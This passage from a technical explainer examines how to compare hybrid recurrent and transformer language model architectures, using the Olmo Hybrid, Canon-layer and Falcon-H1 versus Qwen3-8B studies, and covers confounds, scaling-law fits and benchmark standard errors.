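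Small experiments can miss real differences between architectures. In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Allen-Zhu found that most architectures scored about the same once carefully tuned. Differences appeared with at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, though Allen-Zhu can't say which change revealed them.

Rankings can also change with model size, so a comparison of small models may favor the wrong design for larger ones. Merrill and colleagues measured bits per byte, where lower is better, on benchmark tasks at seven sizes. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers beat the transformer at the six smallest. At the nominal 760-million-parameter size, the hybrid scored 0.732 and the transformer 0.747. At the next size, 1 billion parameters, the hybrid did worse, scoring 0.698 to the transformer's 0.682.

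A final score also depends on where training happened to stop. In Allen-Zhu's runs, MMLU accuracy moved up and down by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, which is more than many differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu therefore compares whole training curves. If the baseline finishes after T tokens and the new model first reaches the same accuracy after t tokens, then:

tokens saved = 1 − t / T

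Slower steps reduce the benefit of needing fewer training tokens, as they do with optimiser speed-ups. A design that needs 30 percent fewer tokens but takes 13 percent longer per step saves about 21 percent of the training time (1 − 0.70 × 1.13).

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid 7B has three Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers for every attention layer. Olmo 3 7B has sliding-window attention in place of the GDN layers, so comparing the two models tests GDN against sliding-window attention rather than full attention. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens before mid-training.

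The hybrid matched Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and its final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. The reduction therefore depends on the measure, and both figures come from only one training run per architecture.

Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean", and list several remaining differences:

- **Pretraining data:** The hybrid trained on the improved data mixture made for Olmo 3 32B.
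- **Learning rate:** The hybrid followed a standard cosine schedule, while Olmo 3 7B's schedule had several separately designed parts. The two were similar for most of the run.
- **Size:** The hybrid is narrower and has about 3 percent more parameters.
- **Mid-training:** The hybrid used batches twice as large and more heavily filtered data. The team also merged two mid-training runs, as in the recipe for Olmo 3 32B.
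- **Long-context training:** The hybrid trained on 100 billion tokens at this stage, while Olmo 3 7B trained on 50 billion.

The data mixture is the most worrying difference during pretraining. In preliminary runs with Olmo 3 7B's original mixture, the hybrid showed similar trends early in training, so the new data probably don't explain the whole advantage. But the team didn't retrain the 7-billion-parameter transformer on the new mixture, so nobody knows how much of the advantage comes from the data.

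The next table shows average scores at each stage, with Olmo 3 first and Olmo Hybrid second. The Olmo 3 scores differ slightly from those quoted earlier because the team reran the tests with newer software.

| Benchmarks | After pretraining | After mid-training | After long-context training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 23.3 / 27.0 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 54.6 / 55.1 |
| Coding | 19.6 / 17.1 | 32.1 / 32.9 | 30.9 / 32.4 |
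| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 / 67.4 | 67.3 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 70.0 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 / 75.5 | 78.2 / 81.3 | 78.2 / 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 / 66.8 | 71.3 / 73.6 | 72.5 / 72.9 |

Mid-training raised Olmo 3's mathematics score by 36.5 points, while the hybrid's lead in mathematics was never more than 3.7 points. The hybrid's lead on multiple-choice questions was more consistent, at 2 to 4 points throughout. The hybrid trailed in coding and general question answering after pretraining but led slightly in both after mid-training.

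Four other benchmarks were not used to develop Olmo 3. On these, at the end of long-context training, the hybrid led by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.2 on BBH, but trailed by 0.9 on a coding test and 0.2 on a mathematics test.

### Long inputs and post-training

The hybrid's largest gains came on RULER, a benchmark that tests retrieval and tracking in long inputs. Part of the gain comes from how the team extended the context length. Attention layers in both models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. One extension method, YaRN, rescales the slower rotations to cover longer texts. Another, DroPE, removes the position encoding.

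| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 with YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid with DroPE leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points. When both use YaRN, the lead is 6.0 points, so switching the hybrid to DroPE adds the other 8.1. The 6.0 points may also include a benefit from the extra long-context training. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because GDN layers already carry information about order. They didn't report a test of Olmo 3 with DroPE, so it is unclear whether DroPE would help the transformer just as much.

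The team then applied most of Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid, without reinforcement learning. The data were the same except for some added examples of tool use. The table gives the hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 in points:

| Benchmark | Training on long reasoning | Training on direct answers | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | +5.6 | +4.8 | +4.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | +0.5 | −3.7 | −12.0 |
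| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | −2.4 | +1.6 | −10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −2.3 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| AlpacaEval 3 (chat) | +5.1 | +3.8 | +13.0 |

After preference training, the hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but fell well behind on some reasoning tests. The team had used a recipe designed for Olmo 3 without adapting it, so this result doesn't show that hybrids reason worse.

The hybrid's evaluation scores dropped sharply unless the team switched off two optimisations in the software that runs the model. They suspect that small rounding errors build up as a GDN layer updates its memory token by token, which doesn't happen in an attention layer. Identical software settings can therefore put one architecture at a disadvantage.

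### Predicting larger models from small ones

For a cleaner comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure GDN models and hybrids with nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All had the same data and optimiser settings. Each size had five training lengths, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they fitted a scaling law to the 35 resulting losses:

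L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If everything else in the equation stays the same, a model with a lower B needs less data to reach the same loss.

When the team fitted all five constants freely, the uncertainty was too large to distinguish the architectures. They then fixed both exponents at 0.22:

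| | Transformer | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 94.9 (89.3 to 101.4) | 83.7 (79.9 to 87.0) |
| A | 66.6 (61.9 to 69.4) | 65.1 (62.8 to 67.3) |
| E | 1.55 (1.52 to 1.58) | 1.58 (1.56 to 1.59) |

The 95 percent intervals, shown in brackets, overlap for every parameter except B. The difference in B supports the claim that the hybrid learns more from each token, but the precision of the intervals depends on assuming the same exponents for both architectures. The hybrid also has a slightly higher E, a disadvantage that matters more as the token count grows.

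Predictions for larger models are much less certain. At 10²⁰ operations, within the range of the experiments, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.04 to 0.10 lower than the transformer's. At 10²² operations, about ten times the compute of the largest run, the best estimate is 0.04 lower, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher, so the fit doesn't show which architecture is better at that scale.

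The projected savings in tokens are similarly uncertain. At 7 billion parameters, the transformer needs an estimated 1.68 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss, with an interval of 0.91 to 3.47. At 70 billion parameters, the projection is 1.89 times as many, with an interval of 0.71 to 5.81.

The fitted equations predicted the final losses of Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B to within 0.3 percent, despite different learning-rate schedules. For Olmo 3 32B, the error was 1.7 percent, or about 0.03 in loss. That is roughly the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models, so even a fairly accurate prediction may not be good enough to rank two architectures.

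Lower loss may not bring an equal gain on benchmark tasks. On the team's benchmark measure, the hybrid's lead over the transformer shrank from 0.078 bits per byte at the smallest model size to 0.013 at the largest.

### Sixty-four runs with and without local mixing

Allen-Zhu's experiment has four controls: using a fixed corpus, tuning every model, matching resources and training, and testing only base models. In the 64 runs, 16 models were transformers and 48 were linear models, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on 1 trillion tokens, except for some of the smallest transformers, which were trained on 2 trillion.

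Half the runs included Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it. These layers increase a transformer's parameter count by less than 0.2 percent. The linear models already had a similar operation, a short convolution, at one point in each block, and Canon added three more.

Here are the results at 8 billion parameters, without and with Canon layers:

| Model | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU |
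| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 → 67.2 | 61.6 → 61.6 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 → 68.0 | 61.3 → 63.0 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 63.1 → 64.0 |

The transformer's gain is small but consistent. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers averaged higher than the best one without them. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers matched the plain one's final score with about 28 percent fewer training tokens. Allen-Zhu also reduced the transformer's position encoding when adding the layers, so the gain is the combined effect of both changes.

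All the linear models in the table matched or beat the plain transformer, but they did much worse on Allen-Zhu's birth-year retrieval test, described in the section on context length. Every model was right at least 99 percent of the time without background text, but with 2,000 tokens of background text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68 percent, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97 percent.

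A common test, which hides a "special magic number" in a long text, largely failed to reveal this weakness. With about 500 tokens of text, every model scored at least 99 percent. Allen-Zhu thinks the artificial sentence is easy to remember because it stands out, unlike an ordinary birth year. Whether linear models appear to have solved retrieval can therefore depend on the test.

The linear models' small lead on the standard benchmarks could have come from their extra training steps. Even at 8 billion parameters, where the sequence lengths were equal, they took three times as many steps. If the unequal lengths and step counts described earlier helped the linear models, as Allen-Zhu believes, their failure at retrieval is even more convincing, because they failed despite the advantage.

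### What the delta rule contributes

GDN does well in both projects, but the explanations differ. Merrill and colleagues chose GDN partly because, in the form they use, it can track changing information in ways that transformers and Mamba-2 can't. Allen-Zhu suspects that on standard benchmarks, the delta rule mostly makes neighbouring tokens easier to use, which a much simpler layer can also do.

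Allen-Zhu compared GDN2 with GLA5, which closely matches it but has no delta rule. Canon layers nearly eliminated GDN2's lead in benchmark average, leaving the two at most 0.3 points apart, with almost identical training losses. The change was largest in the smallest models, where GDN2 went from 1.1 points ahead to 0.3 behind. At 8 billion parameters, its lead fell only from 0.4 to 0.2 points, and it still led by 1 point on MMLU, so the delta rule may have a small benefit of its own.

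Merrill and colleagues found that hybrids with GDN beat those with Mamba-2 at every size. They didn't test GLA, though, and GDN differs from Mamba-2 in more than the delta rule.

Olmo Hybrid's GDN layers also contain short convolutions over four tokens, which Olmo 3 lacks and which may account for some of the hybrid's advantage. In Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs, GDN2 with only its built-in convolution led the plain transformer by 2.5 points on MMLU. Adding Canon layers to the transformer reduced that lead to 0.7 points. Retraining Olmo 3 with short convolutions would be the corresponding test for Olmo.

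Merrill and colleagues' design supports the claim that a hybrid with GDN layers can beat a strong transformer after realistic pretraining and mid-training, but it can't show which of the hybrid's components helped. Allen-Zhu's design is better for testing individual components, but its main runs stopped at 1 or 2 trillion tokens and included no hybrids. The delta rule's contribution might be larger or smaller in a model that also has attention layers.

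### Small synthetic tasks

Researchers can also train tiny models on artificial tasks that each require particular skills. Merrill and colleagues built their tasks from short pieces of code. In the state-tracking task, the code repeatedly swaps the values of five variables, and the model must give the final value of one of them. In the recall task, the model must look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. In the combined task, the model must track a variable and then use its value to find the right entry.

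They trained four-layer models with several settings and reported the best run for each design. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with 128 swaps, 128 list entries or both:

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Pure GDN | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State tracking | 20 | 23 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 50 | 96 | 68 | 100 |
| Combined | 50 | 54 | 64 | 100 |

The hybrid's success depends on a change to the GDN update. Apart from the fading factor, standard GDN multiplies what the memory holds for a key by 1 − β, which lies between 0 and 1. The team's version uses 1 − 2β, which can be negative, so the layer can swap two stored values in one step. Without this change, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 36 percent on state tracking and 57 percent on the combined task.

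The same change made almost no difference on ordinary text and benchmark questions, so a large gain on a synthetic task doesn't guarantee any gain in language modelling. Hybrids with 1 billion parameters scored 0.669 bits per byte with the change and 0.667 without it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may contradict their theory that the hybrid is efficient because it is better at tracking state.

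Allen-Zhu has had more success with synthetic tasks. Experiments with models below 100 million parameters had shown that Canon layers help, that adding Canon layers to GLA makes it match GDN, and that linear models retrieve poorly. All three findings held in the larger runs. Each synthetic run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a real one, so a researcher can test many more designs and seeds.

Synthetic tasks can also measure skills that ordinary pretraining barely teaches. For example, almost all of Allen-Zhu's large models failed to link two facts, so their scores couldn't be used to rank the architectures. When the training data included many multi-step retrieval examples, even small transformers with Canon layers learned the skill much faster than the linear models. This shows which architecture learns the skill more easily from examples, but not whether the advantage would matter for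 a model trained on web text.

### Comparing predictions token by token

Two matched models with the same tokenizer can also be compared one prediction at a time. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B the same texts and recorded each model's loss on every token:

gap = transformer's loss − hybrid's loss

A positive gap means the hybrid gave the correct token a higher probability. The average gap was 0.038 for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 for function words, such as "of" and "the". A gap of 0.038 corresponds to a probability about 4 percent higher. The hybrid's advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones, and it almost disappeared when the token completed a long phrase repeated from earlier in the text.

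This pattern fits what the layers do. Both models have attention layers, which can find an earlier copy of a phrase or the bracket that needs closing. Recurrent layers may help more when predicting the next word requires keeping track of what has happened in a story or program.

In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had a given attribute, and the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets. But the tests don't show which layers are responsible. Li and Merrill describe the two models' data mixtures as closely matched, although Olmo Hybrid's training report describes a different mixture from Olmo 3 7B's. Better data could also improve the prediction of content words.

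Li and Merrill's results for three smaller models avoid that problem because all three trained on the same mixture. The models were a transformer, a hybrid and a pure GDN model, each with 1 billion parameters. The transformer and the pure GDN model had similar losses over all tokens. The pure GDN model did better on content words and similar tokens that didn't repeat an earlier phrase, but on tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the two models with attention. Separating the tokens to find these differences required no extra training or model runs.

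### Converting a trained model

Training two large models from scratch is too expensive for most researchers. A cheaper design starts with one trained transformer and replaces some of its attention layers:

1. Copy the transformer and replace, say, three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The new layers can often reuse the old weights that produce queries, keys and values.
2. Train the new layers to reproduce the outputs of the layers they replaced.
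3. Train the whole converted model for a while on ordinary text, or on the original model's predictions.
4. Compare it with the original.

A model converted from attention to recurrent layers shares a tokenizer and almost all its training data with the original, and the conversion may need only a small fraction of the original compute. However, the comparison favours the original architecture, because the unchanged weights were trained alongside attention and the new layers have had much less training. If the converted model scores lower, the cause may be the recurrent layers, the damage done by replacing parts of a working model, or too little training afterwards.

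A good score from a converted model is also hard to interpret. The model gets most of its knowledge from the original transformer, so matching the transformer's score shows that recurrent layers can do much of what attention does in a finished model. It doesn't show that a hybrid would have learned as much from scratch, or with as few tokens. If the converted model scores higher than the original, the extra training may be the reason.

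Two controls would reduce these problems. The first is to give the original model the same additional training, which removes any advantage from the extra data. The second is to make another copy of the original model and replace the same layers with new attention layers, prepared and trained in the same way as the recurrent ones. Comparing the two converted copies then removes much of the effect of damage caused by replacement, though their remaining weights still come from a model that learned with attention.

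## Checking a published comparison step by step

Most published comparisons include no matched baseline, so readers must work out from the developers' reports what a gap in scores could mean. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for practice. It compares a family of hybrid models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi with well-known transformers. In every Falcon-H1 layer, attention heads and recurrent Mamba-2 heads process the same input in parallel.

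The transformer Qwen3-8B is the closest rival to the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model. The Falcon base model scored higher on 11 of 17 benchmarks, and Zuo and colleagues attribute its strength in science, maths and code to its "architectural and data choices". However, Qwen3-8B has the higher average across all 17, 67.1 to 65.8, because it leads by such large margins in coding.

### What the developers disclose

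An audit starts with a table of everything that differs. These entries come from *Falcon-H1* and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025):

| | Falcon-H1-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Hybrid, 44 layers, 7.59 billion parameters | Transformer, 36 layers, about 8 billion parameters |
| Tokenizer | 130,048 entries | 151,669 entries |
| Training tokens | About 12 trillion | About 36 trillion |
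| Training compute (6ND) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute used to generate data | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Data mixture | Percentages for each type of text | Types of text only, percentages undisclosed |
| Contamination checks in pretraining | Maths data only, against popular maths benchmarks | Undisclosed |
| Optimiser | AdamW, batches of 8 million tokens | Undisclosed |
| Sequence length in training | Mostly 16K, extended to 256K | Mostly 4K, extended to 32K |
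| Post-training | Instruction tuning, then preference training | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models |
| Evaluation in *Falcon-H1* | Mostly likelihood scoring | The same, with thinking mode switched off |

Training Qwen3-8B took about three times as much compute. The token counts don't measure equal amounts of text, because the tokenizers differ. Both teams also trained on large amounts of text written by other models, and neither estimate includes the compute used to generate it.

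TII's model card, *Falcon H1 7B Base*, lists most of the scores but not the token counts or the evaluation settings.

### Whether the gap exceeds the noise

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If a model gets 80 percent of them right, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319) = 0.011, or 1.1 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a gap of less than about 3 points could be chance.

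*Falcon-H1* prints its scores without standard errors, but they are easy to calculate from the number of questions. Here are six of the benchmarks for the base models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Falcon-H1-7B | Qwen3-8B | Falcon's lead | Standard error of the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 77.4 | 76.6 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 48.4 | 48.3 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 73.5 | 83.0 | −9.6 | 1.6 |
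| MATH, hardest level | 1,324 | 34.7 | 28.9 | +5.8 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 67.7 | 87.8 | −20.1 | 4.5 |
| MBPP | 378 | 78.6 | 75.1 | +3.4 | 3.1 |

Only three of these gaps are clearly larger than the noise, and Qwen3-8B is ahead in two of them.

These standard errors treat the two results as independent, which wastes information when both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question. Some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both. Those questions add to the uncertainty of each model's score but tell us nothing about which model is better, and they cancel out when we subtract one model's result from the other's on each question. If r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions, the standard error of the difference becomes:

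paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose one model gets 1,055 of the 1,319 questions right and another gets 1,088, a gap of 2.5 points. The unpaired standard error is 1.5 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 and includes zero. Suppose we also know that both models got the same 995 questions right, the first alone got another 60, and the second alone got another 93. The paired standard error is 0.9 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 4.3, so the second model is probably better.

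The same could happen with MMLU in the Falcon comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of Falcon's 0.75-point lead would fall from 0.50 to 0.36, making the lead barely significant. Nobody can check this from the published averages, but both models are open, so an evaluator could rerun them and record their answers to each question.

The simple formula can also make a result look too precise. MGSM, on which Falcon leads by 6.7 points, consists of 250 maths problems translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in German will often fail it in French too. For Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled MGSM's standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. In the worst case, the translations add no information and the benchmark effectively has only 250 questions. The unpaired standard error of Falcon's lead would then be about 4 points,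 so the lead might be due to chance.

### Noise from training and sampling

The formula covers only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. If either team trained its model again with a different random seed, the scores would change, and testing on more questions wouldn't reduce that variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained small models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. But in the *DataDecide* experiments described earlier, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some corpora.

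If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point for each model, seed variation alone gives the difference between two models a standard deviation of 1.4 points, almost twice Falcon's lead on MMLU. Falcon's lead on the hardest MATH problems would still be significant, with a combined standard error of 2.3 points. If the standard deviation between seeds were 2 points for each model, the combined standard error would be 3.4 points, and that lead would no longer be significant either.

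Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next, by 2 to 3 points on MMLU in Allen-Zhu's runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that averaging scores over a model's intermediate checkpoints consistently helped. Readers can do this only if the developer has released those checkpoints.

Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from sampling at temperatures above 0, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance.

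The sources of noise that matter depend on the question. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore variation from training seeds, because the models are already fixed, but someone making a claim about the training recipe or architecture has to account for it.

### One model, two sets of scores

Both reports give scores for the Qwen3-8B base model, so we can see how much the evaluation settings matter:

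| Benchmark | In *Falcon-H1* | In Qwen's report | Known difference in settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 76.6 | 76.9 | None, five examples in both |
| BBH | 58.4 | 78.4 | Likelihood scoring or written reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.3 | 56.7 | Likelihood scoring or written reasoning |
| GSM8K | 83.0 | 89.8 | Five examples or four |
| HumanEval and MBPP (average of four versions) | 77.3 | 67.7 | None stated |

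Falcon-H1-7B scored 60.6 on BBH, 2 points above Qwen3-8B under the Falcon team's settings but 18 points below the score Qwen published for Qwen3-8B. In coding, Falcon-H1-7B averaged 69.2, which is 8 points below the Falcon team's result for Qwen3-8B but nearly 2 points above Qwen's published figure. Mixing scores from different reports could therefore change which model ranks higher on BBH or in coding.

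Zuo and colleagues avoided this by running every model themselves with the same software. Their BBH settings don't seem to affect only Qwen3-8B, since Gemma 3 12B also scored 20 points lower than in Qwen's report. But neither report gives Falcon's BBH score when it writes out its reasoning, so an evaluator should test both models with and without written reasoning.

### The remaining differences

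The next table gives a rough judgement of each difference between the base models. The last column lists which of the three questions (which shipped model, which recipe, which architecture) the difference makes harder to answer.

| Difference | Probably helps | Can an evaluator remove it? | Confounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Qwen | Only by retraining | Recipe, architecture |
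| Training data | Falcon, for each token | Partly, with equal fine-tuning | Architecture |
| Tokenizer | Falcon, in maths | Only by retraining | Architecture |
| Sequence length | Falcon, slightly | Only by retraining | Architecture |
| Optimiser and tuning | Unclear | Only by retraining | Architecture |
| Prompt and scoring | Depends on the benchmark | Yes | All three |

Falcon's results are more impressive given the compute difference, since it roughly matched a model that used three times as much. Better data could be the reason. By the end of training, rewritten code and maths made up 35 percent of Falcon-H1-7B's data. The team trained small models on individual sources and used benchmark results to decide which sources to keep, which is a mild form of training on the test task. The Qwen team also tuned its mixture with small models, so we can't tell which model was trained more on the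 test task. Fine-tuning both models equally on GSM8K's training set would help control for this and take little compute.

Zuo and colleagues write that a model's capabilities come mainly from its data. On a recall test with inputs of 131,000 tokens, their 34-billion-parameter model scored 56.6 and Qwen3-32B scored 86.1. They attribute this nearly 30-point gap to training data rather than architecture. They may be right, but then training data could also explain a 6-point lead.

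The tokenizer is a plausible cause of Falcon's clearest lead, on hard MATH problems. The team added common LaTeX commands, such as those for fractions and square roots, to the vocabulary, which could be done for any transformer. When they trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same data, the one with the extra tokens did better on most of the four maths benchmarks they tried.

Longer training sequences may have helped too, because Falcon's team saw better results at 16K than at 4K or 8K. The effect of tuning is harder to judge. According to Falcon's release post, the team jointly tuned the training intensity of 35 groups of parameters. Qwen's team predicted good settings from extensive experiments but didn't publish them.

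Even if architecture alone explained the difference in scores, the recurrent heads might not be the cause, because Falcon-H1-7B also has more layers than Qwen3-8B. Falcon's developers trained a matched pair that shows how much depth can matter. Falcon-H1-1.5B has 24 layers and Falcon-H1-1.5B-Deep has 66 narrower ones, with nearly the same number of parameters and identical training settings. The deeper base model scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU, 4.4 on hard MATH problems and 16.7 on GSM8K. Each model was trained only once, and their depths differ far more than those of Falcon-H1-7B and Qwen3-8B. Still, this pair provides better evidence about the effect of architecture than the comparison with Qwen does.

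The team also varied the balance between attention, recurrent and feed-forward parts in models with 1.2 billion parameters. The smallest share of attention they tried gave the lowest loss. But every model was a hybrid, so the experiment can't show that hybrids beat transformers.

### Comparing the post-trained versions

Falcon's lead looks much larger after post-training. Here are the scores of both models before and after, all with likelihood scoring:

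| Benchmark | Falcon-H1-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 77.4 → 76.8 | 76.6 → 71.6 |
| BBH | 60.6 → 62.3 | 58.4 → 47.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.4 → 51.8 | 48.3 → 34.6 |
| GPQA | 36.6 → 36.3 | 35.7 → 25.8 |

On MMLU-Pro, Falcon's lead grew from 0.1 to 17.1 points, mostly because Qwen's score fell by 13.6 points. Qwen's GPQA score is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but when the models wrote out answers to GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset, Qwen scored 43.1 and Falcon 56.9. Likelihood scoring therefore probably understates what the post-trained Qwen3-8B can do. The listed settings don't show whether the harness used each model's chat template, which could be part of the problem. Falcon's 14-point lead on written answers is better evidence that it was stronger in science with thinking mode off.

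Switching off thinking mode makes the two models answer similarly, but it also removes a feature available to Qwen's users. This matters most in maths. Falcon-H1-7B scored 16.0 percent on AIME 2024 after its original post-training. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports 88.1 percent for a later model with the same architecture and extensive reasoning training. Post-training can therefore change scores on this test by far more than any gap between Falcon-H1-7B and Qwen3-8B in the original comparison.

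### What the evidence supports

The comparison can help someone choose between the shipped models, provided they plan to use Qwen without thinking and give most weight to the tests with written answers. It can't show which recipe is better, because the architectures differ, or which architecture is better, because the recipes differ. It does say something about recipe and architecture combined. The strongest claim it supports is roughly this:

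Under the same evaluation settings, the Falcon-H1-7B and Qwen3-8B base models performed at a broadly similar level, with each clearly stronger in some areas. Falcon-H1-7B used about a third as much training compute, not counting the compute used to generate data.

The evidence does not support the claim that Falcon-H1-7B is better at hard maths because it combines attention with Mamba-2. Supporting that claim would require comparing it with a transformer trained with Falcon's recipe, preferably with the same number of layers and more than one seed.

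A claim about speed requires fewer checks, because the training data hardly affect how fast a model produces each token. *Falcon-H1R* measured 20 to 100 percent higher throughput than Qwen3-8B for long outputs and larger batches. But the Falcon model also stores keys and values for only 2 heads per layer, compared with 8 for Qwen3-8B. A transformer could do the same, so the recurrent heads may not account for all of the speedup.

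### A checklist for reporting a comparison

In addition to the details of tuning and context length listed earlier, a report should state:

- which question the comparison is meant to answer, and the exact versions of the models
- each model's tokenizer, parameters used per token, training tokens and estimated compute, including compute for generated data
- the data mixture, the contamination checks and any training on similar tasks
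- the post-training stages, any teacher models, and whether reasoning was on
- the version of the evaluation harness, the full prompts, the chat template, the scoring rule and the output limit
- the number of questions and the paired standard error of each difference, with results for every question available to download
- how many times each model was trained, and how the developers chose the checkpoint
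- whether there is a matched baseline
- "undisclosed" wherever the information is missing
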